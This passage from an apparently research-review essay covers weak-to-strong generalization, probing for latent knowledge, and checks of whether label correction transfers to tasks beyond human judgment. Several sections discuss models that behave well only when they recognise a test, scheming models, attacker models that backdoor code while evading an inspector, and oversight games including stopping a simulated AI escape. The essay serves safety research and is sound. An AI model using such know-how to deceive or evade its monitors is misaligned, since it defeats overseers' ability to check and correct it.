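"Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models" defines easy and hard questions as the easiest and hardest quarters of each dataset. For the addition task, difficulty depends on the size of the smaller of the two numbers being added. The paper trains probes on the models' activations for Alice's easy questions, where the models are truthful, and tests them on Bob's hard questions, where the models make systematic errors. The probes therefore face harder questions and a new kind of error at the same time.

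The best probe recovered 75% of the gap between the baseline and the ceiling, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.79. The baseline was a probe trained to reproduce Bob's answers, with an average AUROC of 0.53, and the ceiling was a probe trained with gold labels on Alice's questions, with an AUROC of 0.87. Recovery ranged from 40% on science questions to 92% on another task, excluding two datasets where the gap was too small for a reliable figure.

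Probes that need no labels did worse, and adding the hard cases to their training data made them worse still. One such method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), looks for a direction along which a statement and its negation receive opposite scores. It recovered 54% when fitted to Alice's easy questions, but only 15% when fitted to all questions. Another method fell from 54% to 36%. Both dropped even though the researchers used gold labels in the runs with all questions to decide which end of the direction meant "true". A plausible explanation is that Bob's mistakes formed a pattern at least as prominent as the truth. For the company, including the long changes in unsupervised training could therefore do more harm than good.

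Mallen and colleagues also tried to detect untruthful answers without correcting them. They recorded the outputs of probes at every layer for Alice's easy questions, then measured how far each new case lay from this normal pattern. This distance separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of 0.95. Using the detector also requires a threshold, which Mallen and colleagues warn may be difficult to choose when the normal examples are all easy, because truthful answers to hard questions might look abnormal too.

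These are some of the best results for a new kind of error, but the experimental design favors the probes. Mallen and colleagues point out that they trained knowledge of the truth into their models, while Roger and colleagues did not. The name in the prompt also determined whether the models made mistakes. An ordinary weak supervisor that misses an interaction flaw may have no knowledge of it for a probe to retrieve. Probing the strong student might work better if the student can detect the flaw but has learned to copy the weak labels.

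### Misleading features, lopsided data and unanswerable questions

*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* describes tests of probes and prompting methods under three difficulties that the researchers expect in real work beyond human ability. The methods could use gold labels for an easy task, unlabelled cases from a harder task, or both. The easy task was deciding which of two numbers is larger. The researchers did not test fine-tuning or any method that trains on weak labels, so the results are most relevant to probes that might form part of a correction method.

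The researchers first added a misleading feature to a task in which the methods had to choose between a right and a wrong solution to a GSM8K problem. When the prompt included a statement that a professor favoured one of the two answers, chosen at random, accuracy fell by more than 10 points for most methods. Extra punctuation in one of the solutions usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and a different verb tense by less than 2. The harm seems to depend on how prominent the feature is to the model, though the researchers did not measure prominence separately.

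In another dataset, the models judged political statements. When the prompt asked whether a statement was factually correct, almost all the methods gave answers that matched its political leaning better than its accuracy. A theoretical analysis in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) separates student errors caused by such accidental associations from those caused by random label noise. For the company, a prominent feature might be a well-known engineer's name on a change. A corrector could learn to trust the name, and the short changes might never reveal the problem.

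The second difficulty was imbalanced data. The researchers took sequences of computer commands, some of which downloaded and ran harmful software, and varied the share of safe sequences in the unlabelled training set. When 99% or 100% of the sequences were safe, no method that learned from this set had an AUROC above 0.75. The imbalance could not affect a probe trained only on the number comparisons. Its AUROC was 0.87 with a 70-billion-parameter model but only 0.67 with an 8-billion-parameter model.

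This test matters to the company because unsafe changes are probably rare in its pile. The scores may even be too favourable, because a method could have picked up on a difference in style. A smaller model had written at least one command in 58% of the safe sequences but in none of the harmful ones. But imbalance did not always hurt performance. In a test with GSM8K solutions, two kinds of unsupervised probe did as well or better when every training solution was wrong, but clearly worse when every one was right.

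The third difficulty was questions with no right answer. The researchers mixed GSM8K solutions with political opinions and checked whether the methods gave confident scores to the mathematics and middling ones to the opinions. They measured the share of the total variation in scores that came from variation within the mathematics. This share would be 50% if the methods treated both kinds of statement alike, and close to 100% if they gave every opinion the same middling score. Every method stayed below 60%, including some with an AUROC above 0.8 on the mathematics. The researchers admit that the mixture is artificial, but the result is a reason for caution about using such scores to decide which of the company's changes still need an engineer.

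The researchers also tried combining the easy labels with unsupervised training and pooling the votes of many probes. These methods sometimes helped, but none did so reliably across the three difficulties.

The researchers are most concerned about failures that nobody notices. These methods are most useful where gold labels do not exist, but without gold labels a bad result looks the same as a good one. If people relied on such a method to catch AI systems breaking the law in ways that humans would miss, its weakness might stay hidden until it caused a catastrophe. The researchers recommend testing on data that contains the difficulties expected in use. The company could do this with its old pile of changes by keeping unsafe changes as rare as they are in practice and removing every change with an interaction flaw from the trusted subset.

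## What must hold for the result to carry over to superhuman tasks

Suppose a correction method does well even on a test that includes these difficulties. With gold labels for short code changes only, it repaired most of the wrong labels on long ones, and the company now wants to use it on changes that no engineer can judge. The argument for doing so is that the method coped with the move from easy cases to hidden ones, so it will also cope with the move from everything people can label to the tasks they can't. That argument needs at least five premises:

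1. The move beyond human judgment is similar in size and kind to the move from easy cases to hidden ones.
2. The weak supervisor makes the same kinds of mistake on superhuman tasks as on hidden cases.
3. The strong student knows the answers to superhuman tasks, and training can draw them out as easily as before.
4. Every case has a definite right answer.
5. Nothing works against the correction, whether the student itself or another system that benefits from its mistakes.

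### Cases that defeated the experts

A hidden case has a gold label because somebody managed to answer it. Suppose 300 of the company's old changes are very long, and senior engineers reached a verdict on 200 of them. The other 100 were too hard for the engineers to judge, so they never entered the hidden set. If the method is right on 80% of the 200 but only 50% of the 100, its accuracy on all 300 is 70%, but the test will show 80%. Superhuman tasks probably resemble the 100 changes the engineers couldn't judge more than the 200 they could.

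One reply is that the step need not be large. Burns and colleagues hope to align the first models that can automate alignment research, then have those models work on aligning stronger ones. They suggest that people may then need to bridge a gap of only about four orders of magnitude in effective compute, a measure of the computation behind a model. The models in their experiments spanned seven. But this comparison only covers how much stronger the student is than its supervisor, and a change that nobody can judge may still differ in kind from one that is merely difficult.

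### Mistakes that are easy to copy

A model trained on human writing becomes good at predicting what people will say. If people then supervise it on tasks they don't understand, it may learn to give the answer a person would give instead of its own best answer. Burns and colleagues call this problem imitation saliency and warn that their experiments capture only part of it, because their student models were not trained to predict the small models that supervised them. Larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones did, but that trend could reverse with human supervisors.

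They tested an extreme version by adding the weak model's verdict to every prompt, so that the student could imitate it without effort. Average recovery fell from about 0.2 to 0.002 under plain training, and from about 0.8 to 0.05 with the confidence loss, where the uncertainty was too large to distinguish the result from zero. No real supervisor writes its answer into the question, but the experiment shows that easy imitation can nearly eliminate recovery.

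*Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) gives a theoretical account in which a supervisor's mistakes harm the student when they fall in patterns that the student represents well and the supervisor represents poorly. A small model's mistakes are therefore an uncertain guide to how human mistakes would affect even the same student.

The number of weak labels also matters, because with unlimited data, plain training should end in perfect imitation of the weak labels and zero recovery. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) points to large experiments in which adding more examples labelled by the weaker model eventually eliminated the student's advantage, even when the student was far more capable. A test with 10,000 weak labels could therefore show more recovery than real training with 10 million would.

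Results from one supervisor may also be unrepresentative. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* compared 20 weak models that differed only in their random starting points, and their accuracy varied much more on unfamiliar data than on familiar data.

Researchers can reduce these differences by using people as the weak supervisors. Burns and colleagues suggest using labels from third-grade pupils, and the company could ask hurried engineers to label its old changes. The test would then include human mistakes, although people may make different ones on changes that nobody understands.

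### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

A student can benefit from its earlier training without having memorised any hidden answer, as long as that training included examples of people doing the task well. The training data for the GPT-4 family included chess games between players rated 1,800 or higher, and very likely many science questions like the ones in the tests. Burns and colleagues call this pretraining leakage. There are no human examples of superhuman performance, so a model's knowledge of superhuman tasks may be harder to draw out.

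The researchers answered the objection in part with an experiment on images. The students were DINO models, which learn from photographs without any labels. The supervisor was AlexNet, an older image classifier that was right on 56.6% of the test photographs. They left the DINO models unchanged and trained only a linear probe on their activations.

| Student | Accuracy with AlexNet's labels | Ceiling | Recovery |
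|---|---|---|---|
| DINO ResNet-50 | 60.7% | 63.7% | 58% |
| DINO ViT-B/8 | 64.2% | 74.9% | 42% |

Both students beat their supervisor, although neither had seen classification labels in its earlier training. This is good evidence that weak labels can elicit knowledge a model acquired without human answers. But people can recognise the categories in photographs, and the stronger student recovered a smaller share of its gap than the weaker one.

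As in the tests by Mallen and colleagues, a probe may do better than the student's own output. Burns and colleagues used gold labels to train a linear probe on a group of language tasks. The probe scored 72% on the original student and 78% on a student first fine-tuned on weak labels, well above that student's own answers. Fine-tuning the whole student on gold labels gave 82%. Weak training had therefore made the right answers easier to read out, but the probe still needed gold labels, which for superhuman tasks could come only from easier cases.

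### Questions without a definite answer

Correction needs a right label to restore, and some superhuman tasks may not have one. Chess puzzles have a best move and exam questions have an official answer, but a very long code change may be safe under normal traffic and fail under heavy traffic. Two people who understood it completely might still disagree about whether the risk is acceptable. The methods tested in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* handled such questions badly, giving confident scores to matters of opinion.

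Some of that paper's comparison runs suggest a partial remedy. They used examples that marked political opinions as "indeterminate", or trained a probe to score them 0.5. The company's trusted subset could likewise include changes that its engineers agree have no clear verdict. The company could also ask a narrower question, such as whether a change lets one customer read another's records. That question has an answer even if nobody can find it. However, a change that passes this narrower test could still be dangerous in other ways.

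### Pressure on the correction

A corrector's error rate on a fixed set of code changes is a poor guide to what happens once another system is trained to satisfy it. Suppose the corrector wrongly passes 1% of unsafe changes. If a code-writing model tries 300 unsafe versions, and the corrector's mistakes on them are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%.

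Burns and colleagues measured how accurately their students predicted which chatbot replies people prefer, but did not train a chatbot against those predictions. Their plan assumes that a small amount of such training will be enough, or that researchers can make the student's judgments robust to more of it. As a fallback, they suggest that people could question the student by hand. The company could test robustness by training a code-writing model against its corrector, but engineers would have to judge the new changes that model produced.

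The student might also work against the correction. Burns and colleagues assume that a model fresh from pretraining has no long-term goals and therefore no reason to deceive. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* leaves scheming models out of its tests. A test with hidden answers cannot rule this problem out, because a model that recognises the test could behave well only during the test.

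Researchers can at least instruct a model to act as an opponent. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) had one model add a backdoor to a Python program while another inspected the code. To win, the attacker had to keep the program's ordinary tests passing, cause a wrong output on an input of its choice, and avoid suspicion. More capable attackers won more often, mainly because more of their backdoors worked. Their working backdoors were no more likely to fool the inspector. This is mildly reassuring for the company, but the backdoors were often obvious to people, and each sat in a single program, whereas real attacks can span several files.

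### Smaller steps across a large gap

Engels and colleagues also estimated how oversight weakens as the gap in general ability grows. They measured general ability by a model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of chatbots, and gave each model separate ratings for its skill as overseer and as opponent in four games. They then estimated the overseer's chance of success against a model 400 points above it:

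| Game | Overseer's task | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the debater with the right answer | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the hidden enemy in a group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot the backdoor | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a simulated AI from escaping | 9.4% |

The debate figure is less impressive than it looks, because a judge picking at random would be right half the time. In all four games, success generally became less likely as the gap widened.

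In these estimates, the overseer can already cross the gap in several steps, with each newly checked model overseeing the next. Every step must succeed, so the probabilities multiply. An overseer with an advantage of A points in the game wins with probability 1 / (1 + 10^(−A/400)). Suppose the overseer has an 800-point advantage over an equally capable opponent and loses one point of it for every point by which the opponent is more capable. A single step to an opponent 800 points more capable then succeeds 50% of the time. Two 400-point steps succeed 91% of the time each, or 83% together, and four 200-point steps succeed 88% of the time together. In a game where equally capable players are evenly matched, smaller steps reduce the chance of success, from 9% for one 400-point step to 6% for two 200-point steps.

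In a similar procedure for label correction, each student labels the training data for a slightly larger one. Using two intermediate models improved recovery in the chess experiments of Burns and colleagues, especially for the largest students. It helped only slightly on language tasks and not at all on preferences between chatbot replies. This is probably because chess was the only task where plain training recovered less as the gap between supervisor and student grew. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) found larger improvements when the two models were closer in size. A wide capability gap therefore does harm only on some tasks, and the company would need to find out whether code is one of them.

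### Improving the analogy one difference at a time

Burns and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments differ from the real problem. They propose listing the known differences, building experiments that remove them, and checking whether the results still hold. The image experiment removed pretraining leakage, and the added sentence made imitation easy. This is a reasonable defence, because an analogy gets stronger each time an important difference turns out not to matter.

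Researchers can remove only the differences they have thought of, and a method might work despite each difference alone but fail when several occur together. Testing every combination of the five premises holding or failing would take 32 experiments.

As long as the hidden-label test differs from superhuman tasks, failing it is stronger evidence than passing it. Suppose 30% of candidate methods would work on superhuman tasks, and these pass the test 90% of the time. Suppose also that the others pass 50% of the time because the test is easier than the real task. A pass then raises the chance that a method will work from 30% to 44%, while a failure lowers it to 8%.

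Failing the test is a reason to discard a method only if the test is easier than the superhuman task in every important way, which it may not be. The student models in a test can be too weak to have the abilities a good method would draw out, as perhaps happened when Roger and colleagues tested detection methods on computer programs. If methods that would work passed only 60% of the time for this reason, a failure would lower the chance that a method works to 26%, and it would be too early to discard it.

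### A series of cut-offs

Researchers can test whether one step in difficulty resembles the next by taking several steps within the labelled data. The company could do this with its old changes:

1. Sort the changes into five tiers by length.
2. Trust gold labels from tier 1 only, and score each method on tier 2.
3. Use the result to write down a prediction for tier 3, then reveal that tier's labels. Continue to tier 5.
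4. Repeat with the trusted subset drawn from tiers 1 and 2, then from tiers 1 to 3, keeping its size the same.

Steps 2 and 3 show how well a method works as the gap grows. Step 4 shows whether it works less well across a one-tier gap as the changes get longer. If recovery one tier above the cut-off stays about the same wherever the cut-off is set, the company has some reason to expect similar recovery just beyond its engineers' limit.

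On superhuman tasks, gold labels are unavailable because people don't understand the work well enough to judge it. Tiers based on length don't reproduce this limit, since their boundaries are arbitrary. The company could imitate it by setting the boundaries at the limits of what interns, junior engineers and senior engineers can judge, with more skilled people supplying the hidden answers at each tier.

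The series also shows whether methods keep their ranking. Suppose two methods have these recoveries with gold labels from tier 1 only:

| Gap in tiers | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 0.55 | 0.60 |

A company that tested only the smallest gap would choose A, but B seems to be ahead at the third gap. A stable ranking would be more reassuring if the company compared many methods, because two methods keep their order from one tier to the next half the time by chance, while five do so only one time in 120. Even a stable ranking shows only which method is best, and that method may not be good enough.

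Predicting the recovery itself is much harder. If the superhuman changes lie at a gap of 6, a straight line fitted to method A's results predicts a recovery of 0.18, while a quadratic curve predicts −0.20, meaning the correction would do harm. The line is within 0.02 of all three measured values, so those values give almost no reason to prefer the curve. Recovery might also level off at 0.55. The curves that Engels and colleagues fitted to skill in their games allow for flat stretches at both ends, and three points on a slope are not enough to tell where a flat stretch begins.

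Measurement error makes this worse. With 1,000 hidden cases, the margin of error on recovery in the earlier example was about 0.11. If each of the three results has that margin, the margin on the prediction at gap 6 is 0.32 for the line and 2.1 for the quadratic. Revealing the fourth tier might not show which fit is better, because the line predicts 0.43 there and the quadratic 0.35, and a test of the same size could easily miss a difference of 0.08.

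The choice of 6 is a guess. The company can measure the length of a change that nobody understands, but length may not reflect what makes the change hard. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) offers a richer measure, rating each task's demands and each model's abilities on 18 scales. Predictions based on the demands were substantially better than the best baseline on unfamiliar kinds of task. Similar ratings could show whether superhuman changes make greater demands of the same kinds as the labelled changes or demands of new kinds, but somebody would still have to rate changes that nobody understands.

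### Estimating accuracy without labels

Other researchers try to estimate a model's accuracy on new data without labels for that data. Average Thresholded Confidence, from *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, starts with labelled cases of a familiar kind. If the student is right on 85% of short changes, the company finds the confidence level that 85% of its answers on those changes exceed. It then counts how many answers on long changes exceed the same level. If 70% do, the estimated accuracy is 70%. In tests on images and text, these estimates were two to four times as accurate as those from earlier methods. But the method would fail for a student that is just as confident when it misses an interaction flaw as when it answers correctly.

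Another approach compares models with one another. Under many common kinds of shift, different models' accuracy on new data rises linearly with their accuracy on familiar data. Fitting that line requires labels for the new data, but *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) found that the rate at which pairs of neural networks agree often follows nearly the same line, and measuring agreement requires no labels. Suppose agreement on long changes equals 1.5 times agreement on short ones, minus 60 percentage points. A student that is right on 88% of short changes should then be right on about 72% of long ones.

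The paper does not claim that this always works, and *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) confirms that both patterns fail under some distribution shifts. Shared mistakes are a danger because models that all miss the same flaw still agree.

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* also proves that any assumptions strong enough to determine the accuracy of any given classifier on new data must also determine how likely each answer is for every new input. A company that could justify such assumptions for its hardest changes would already know almost everything it wanted to learn from the correction. Weaker assumptions may still give useful estimates for particular models. The company can test these assumptions on the series of cut-offs by estimating accuracy on each hidden tier and comparing the estimate with the revealed answers.

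### What remains without assumptions

The company can also ask what its data imply if it assumes nothing about the cases it cannot check. Suppose 70% of a pile consists of kinds of change that the trusted subset covers, and the labels on those are 90% accurate. Then

overall accuracy = 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × (accuracy on the other 30%).

Accuracy on the uncovered changes could be anywhere from 0% to 100%. Those changes make up 30% of the pile, so overall accuracy lies between 63% and 93%. More verdicts on the covered kinds of change will not narrow this 30-point range.

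This kind of calculation comes from partial identification, a branch of econometrics in which researchers report every value consistent with the data and their stated assumptions. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, Manski (2026) argues that researchers should begin with weak, credible assumptions and then show what each stronger one adds. The table applies this approach to the company. In the rows that limit how fast accuracy can vary, the uncovered changes are split equally among three tiers, and the labels are 80% accurate at the cut-off.

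| Assumption about the uncovered 30% | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 63% to 93% |
| Labels are no more accurate than on the covered changes | 63% to 90% |
| Accuracy changes by at most 20 points per tier | 75% to 93% |
| Accuracy changes by at most 10 points per tier | 81% to 92% |
| Two thirds of these changes are like the covered ones | 81% to 91% |
| Accuracy changes by at most 5 points per tier | 84% to 90% |
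| Labels are exactly as accurate as on the covered changes | 90% |

The final row's single number is tempting, but it depends on treating the gold labels as missing at random. Manski considers that assumption rarely credible outside ideal randomised experiments. It is especially doubtful here, since the labels are missing because the changes are hard.

Assuming that two thirds of the changes are like the covered ones would make sense if engineers had skipped that two thirds only for lack of time. *Bounding causal effects with an unknown mixture of informative and non-informative missingness* (2024) uses a similar division to narrow its bounds in medical studies, where some patients' results are missing because they are sicker and others' are missing for unrelated reasons.

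The limits on how fast accuracy can change follow *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap* (Khan, Saveski and Ugander, 2023), which estimates how well a decision rule would perform in situations where the existing data contain no examples of its choices. The paper recommends varying the limit to see how much the conclusion depends on it, and stresses that the measure of distance matters. Accuracy might change slowly as code changes get longer but drop sharply when they involve a second subsystem.

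A company that needs 95% accurate labels can reject these without any assumption, because even the best case is 93%. If it needs 80%, it has to justify assuming that accuracy changes by no more than about 10 points per tier. The series of cut-offs can show how fast accuracy changed among the tiers that engineers could judge, but applying that rate to higher tiers again assumes that accuracy changes similarly there.

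## Checks on tasks where the truth arrives by another route

Some answers that nobody can give in advance become known later. A code change that no engineer could judge may run for a year without trouble or bring the system down within a week. Such cases allow a direct check on whether success with hidden labels predicts success beyond human judgment. The correction method is applied while nobody can label the case, and its answer is later compared with the outcome. These cases are scarce, and each kind still differs from superhuman tasks that remain uncheckable.

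### Questions that nobody had answered

The closest existing test is in *UQ* (Nie, Liu and colleagues, 2025). They wanted to score language models on questions without known answers, so they needed a validator, a procedure that takes a question and a proposed answer and accepts or rejects the answer. A validator does the same job as a filter for weak labels. Nie and colleagues compared validators on questions with known answers, tried them on a few similar questions, and then used their main validator on unsolved questions.

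The first stage used Humanity's Last Exam, whose official answers are often disputed. Five models each answered 100 questions. The main validator used the model o3 to check whether each answer fitted the question, had sound facts and logic, and was correct overall. It ran each check three times and rejected the answer if any run found a fault.

This validator judged about 82% of the answers correctly. The published percentages work out to 64 correct answers out of 496, so a validator that rejected everything would have been right 87% of the time. Purity, the share of passed answers that are correct, is more informative. The validator passed 71 answers, of which 22 (31%) were correct, compared with 13% of all the answers. Adding more rounds of checks lowered purity to 26%. Requiring two different models to approve each answer raised it to 40%, but that was only 16 correct answers out of 40.

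For the second stage, Nie and colleagues collected 30 questions with accepted answers from the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange. They report that the validators' accuracy followed a similar pattern to before, without further tuning. With only 30 questions, though, a score of 80% has a margin of error of about 14 points. If the models did as badly as on Humanity's Last Exam, each gave only about four correct answers, too few to measure purity. The researchers also mention that they used these questions to help design the validators, so the test may not have been fully independent.

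The 500 unsolved questions came from about 3 million unanswered ones on the same network. They were at least two years old and had many views and votes. Eight models attempted them, and the researchers asked experts and the original posters to check the answers that passed.

| | Humanity's Last Exam | Unsolved questions |
|---|---|---|
| Answers judged by the validator | 496 | 4,000 |
| Answers passed | 71 (14%) | 193 (5%) |
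| Passed answers with a known verdict | 71 | 106 |
| Correct answers among these | 22 (31%) | 11 (10%) |

At least one answer passed for 144 questions. Experts checked 91 of these and confirmed answers to 10, six of them in mathematics.

The data can't establish that the fall from 31% to 10% is a failure to transfer, although it looks like one. Nie and colleagues warn that the checked answers are biased towards wrong ones, because it is easier to show that an answer is wrong than that it is right. Purity could be anywhere from 6%, if none of the 87 unchecked answers is correct, to 51%, if all of them are, so the validator may have done much worse than on the exam, about as well, or better.

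Purity can also fall without any change in the validator. On the exam, it passed 34% of the correct answers and 11% of the wrong ones. If those rates had stayed the same and only 4% of the new answers had been correct, purity would have dropped to 11%.

However, the pass rate alone shows that these rates changed. A validator that passes 11% of wrong answers should pass about 11% of a batch that is nearly all wrong, but this one passed 5%. Four of the models took part in both tests, and their answers to the unsolved questions also passed 5% of the time. The validator was apparently about half as likely to pass a wrong answer on the unsolved questions. The company could look for a similar shift without gold labels by comparing how often its filter passes labels on short changes and on its hardest ones.

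On the unsolved questions, many of the wrong answers that passed also cited references that do not exist, because the validator could not look references up. There was little reason to look for this mistake on the exam, where most answers are short and an invented reference matters less.

Reviewers also judged 100 answers that four models gave to 25 of the unsolved questions, including answers the validator had rejected. They agreed with the validator on 98, but they found only one correct answer among the 100. A validator that rejected everything would therefore have agreed with them on 99.

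These questions are closer to superhuman tasks than ordinary hidden cases are, because no gold label existed when the validator made its decisions. But experts could still recognise some correct answers, which nobody can do on a superhuman task. As with the company's old changes, the score excludes the cases that experts couldn't judge. Nie and colleagues also acknowledge that some questions may have gone unanswered because they got little attention rather than because they were hard.

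### Records that hold the answer

Researchers can also get past the limits of human judgment by using a task that people do badly but whose answers are on record. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* uses pairs of blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and the task is to identify the man's post. The bloggers had stated their gender, so the gold labels did not depend on anyone's ability to infer it from the writing.

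Five annotators labelled 100 test pairs and were right on 60%. They also labelled 48 pairs to serve as examples for the model, and were right on only 53.8% of those, barely above the 50% expected from guessing.

The researchers compared these human labels with labels that the model produced for itself. Their method searches for a set of labels with a high value of

U = α × P − I.

P measures how well the model can predict each label from all the others, I counts logical contradictions, and α sets the balance between them. Here, it would be a contradiction to label one post as the man's when the pair is shown in one order and the other post as the man's when the order is reversed. The search starts from a few random labels, then adds and revises labels one at a time, mostly keeping the changes that raise U.

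Training on these labels gave 79.7% accuracy, against 80.5% with gold labels and 77.0% with labels from GPT-4o. Prompting the model with pairs carrying people's weak labels did worse than using either its own labels or gold ones.

Inferring a writer's gender from text is a real case of a model doing well where human labels are poor. It also avoids a bias of tests built from expert verdicts, because a pair that every expert would get wrong still has a gold label and can stay in the test. But the model may have found the task easy for a reason that doesn't apply elsewhere. Its training data probably included a great deal of writing by people whose gender was clear from the text, so it only had to combine many faint clues about a familiar idea. Judging a long code change, however, may require following a chain of interactions that no text describes.

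A second experiment shows how the same method can fail. The researchers paired poems so that the "better" one was always the one that mentioned the sun, then asked the model which was better. Its labels were no more accurate than guessing, because it had no information about this preference. On a superhuman task, people would have no gold labels for checking whether their case resembled the blog posts or the poems.

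The blog task could also support a proper test of label correction, which the researchers did not run. The trusted subset would contain gold labels only for pairs on which all five annotators agreed. The method would get the annotators' labels for the rest, and the researchers would score it on the pairs the annotators disagreed on most. Choosing pairs by disagreement doesn't require looking at the gold labels, and the hidden cases would include many that people can't judge.

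If the company ran some of its old changes without fully understanding them, its own incident reports show which ones caused trouble. The lack of a report is weaker evidence that a change was safe, since the conditions that trigger a flaw may not occur for years.

### Proofs that a computer can check

AI systems solved many open problems in mathematics in 2026, and a computer can check some of the proofs. Lean is a programming language in which every step of a proof must follow from earlier ones by fixed rules. If the statement is written correctly and the proof passes, the result holds, even if no mathematician follows the argument.

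Researchers could use this to test a method's trust scores on problems that nobody had solved:

1. Collect proofs written by AI systems in ordinary mathematical language.
2. Have the method give each proof a probability of being right, without access to Lean.
3. Deposit the proofs and scores with an outside party, so that nobody can change them.
4. Translate the proofs into Lean, check them, and compare the results with the deposited scores.

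Some proofs would get no label, because a failed translation into Lean does not show that a proof is wrong. Lean's library may lack the concepts the proof needs. Suppose 40 proofs had trust scores above 0.9, Lean confirmed 24, experts found fatal errors in 6, and the other 10 remained unsettled. Between 60% and 85% of the 40 would then be right. Counting only the settled proofs would give 80%, but this assumes that the unsettled ones are right equally often, which is doubtful.

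No published study appears to have done this on a large scale with scores from a label-correction method. The closest example is First Proof, a set of ten research problems whose authors knew the solutions but withheld them until February 13, 2026. For *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously*, Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026) ran two versions of Aletheia, Google DeepMind's mathematics agent, on the problems. They emailed Aletheia's solutions and their own estimates of correctness to the organisers 52 minutes before the official solutions came out.

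Both versions of the system offered solutions to the same six of the ten problems. Before the deadline, an automatic reviewer marked ten of these twelve solutions correct and called the other two fixable, and the system revised those two. Most of the experts consulted later accepted eight of the ten and one of the two. The reviewer's verdicts could therefore be scored against later judgments, but twelve solutions are far too few to show whether its labels are calibrated. The final verdicts also came from mathematicians rather than Lean, and the mathematicians split five to two on one accepted solution.

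First Proof also shows why verdicts should be fixed in advance. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) explains that the company first thought its proof for the second problem was probably right, then changed its mind after reading the official commentary. If it had published only its later verdicts, its judgment would have looked better than it was. According to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences, the organisers found a few solutions nearly impossible to vet and planned a more formal second round.

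Aletheia's results also allow a comparison between problems with known and unknown answers. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agent attempted 700 problems listed as open on a website that collects the mathematician Paul Erdős's questions. Its internal verifier passed 212 solutions, and mathematicians reached a clear verdict on 200 of these. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) gives Aletheia's results on problems with known solutions.

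| Problems | How often the agent gave a solution | How good the solutions were |
|---|---|---|
| Olympiad-style proofs | 29 of 30 | 98.3% |
| PhD-level exercises | Fewer than 60% | Over 82% |
| Open Erdős problems | 212 of 700 | 31.5% technically correct, 6.5% correct as intended |

The open problems were much harder, and the agent used a substantially weaker model on them, so moving from known to unknown answers can't explain the whole fall. The kind of mistake also changed. Of the 63 technically correct solutions, 50 answered a version of the question that Erdős had not meant, often a trivial one. Exam writers remove such ambiguities in advance, but nobody had done this for many of the open problems.

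Checking the proofs in Lean would not have caught those 50. In an online discussion of the results, Myers (2026) argued that AI systems could use formal proofs to separate the 137 flawed solutions from the 63 technically correct ones, but that formal proofs would help much less in deciding whether a result was interesting. Even when a computer checks the argument, a person still has to check that the formal statement means what it should. Epoch AI faced this risk in its benchmark of 68 open Erdős conjectures written in Lean. AI wrote 18 of the statements, and Epoch AI warned that some might contain errors.

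Late labels can be unreliable in other ways too. *OpenFrontiers* (2026), a collection of open problems, moves problems into a separate set with known answers once someone solves them. It moved four problems resolved in 2026. It also removed two from the known-answer set, one because the answer was already in the literature and the other because an audit found a flaw in the supposed solution.

### From competition proofs to research proofs

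The easy-to-hard problem also applies directly to proof filters. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested a filter on problems with known solutions, but withheld the solutions from it. They used fairly weak models to imitate the situation where problems are beyond a model's reliable ability. One part of the filter searches a proof for possible errors, first in the whole text and then in smaller and smaller pieces. Another part judges whether each suspected error is real and serious enough to invalidate the proof.

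The researchers trained the second part on labelled errors, mostly from competition problems, then tested it on research problems from First Proof. The table shows the percentage of wrong proofs each method rejected while rejecting at most 5% of the correct ones. All the methods used the same underlying model.

| Method | Putnam competition | Research problems |
|---|---|---|
| 16 votes on the whole proof | 38 | 36 |
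| Search for errors, then judge them | 70 | 58 |
| The same, with training | 90 | 62 |

Training added 19 points on the competition problems but only 4 on the research problems. The research score comes from just 59 wrong and 35 correct proofs, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026). Nie, Ye and colleagues also used the test's own correct proofs to choose the rejection threshold, which would not be possible when filtering proofs of unsolved problems.

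When later applied to current research with stronger models, the method found mistakes in all 11 of the OpenAI preprints examined. Experts then confirmed the mistakes, though the main conclusions survived revision. The method also approved proofs of three open conjectures in the Langlands program, a large project linking number theory with other parts of mathematics, and experts later confirmed those proofs. These results are impressive, but the account doesn't include how often the method raised false alarms or approved a wrong proof, so there is no error rate to compare with the benchmark.

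A filter that scores well on a benchmark can also leave experts with many wrong proofs to read when correct proofs are rare. Suppose a filter rejects 58% of wrong proofs and 5% of correct ones. In the research test, where over a third of the proofs were correct, experts would read fewer than two proofs for each correct one they found. If only 1% were correct, they would read about 45.

Machine-checked proofs come closer to a superhuman task than expert-checked answers do, because nobody has to understand the argument to establish the truth. But they are a selected sample, since somebody must be able to state the problem precisely, Lean's library must cover the relevant mathematics, and an AI system must have found a proof. Most superhuman tasks will not meet all three conditions. For example, "this change lets no customer read another's records" might be stated as a theorem about a program,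 but "this change is safe" probably can't.

### Forecasts

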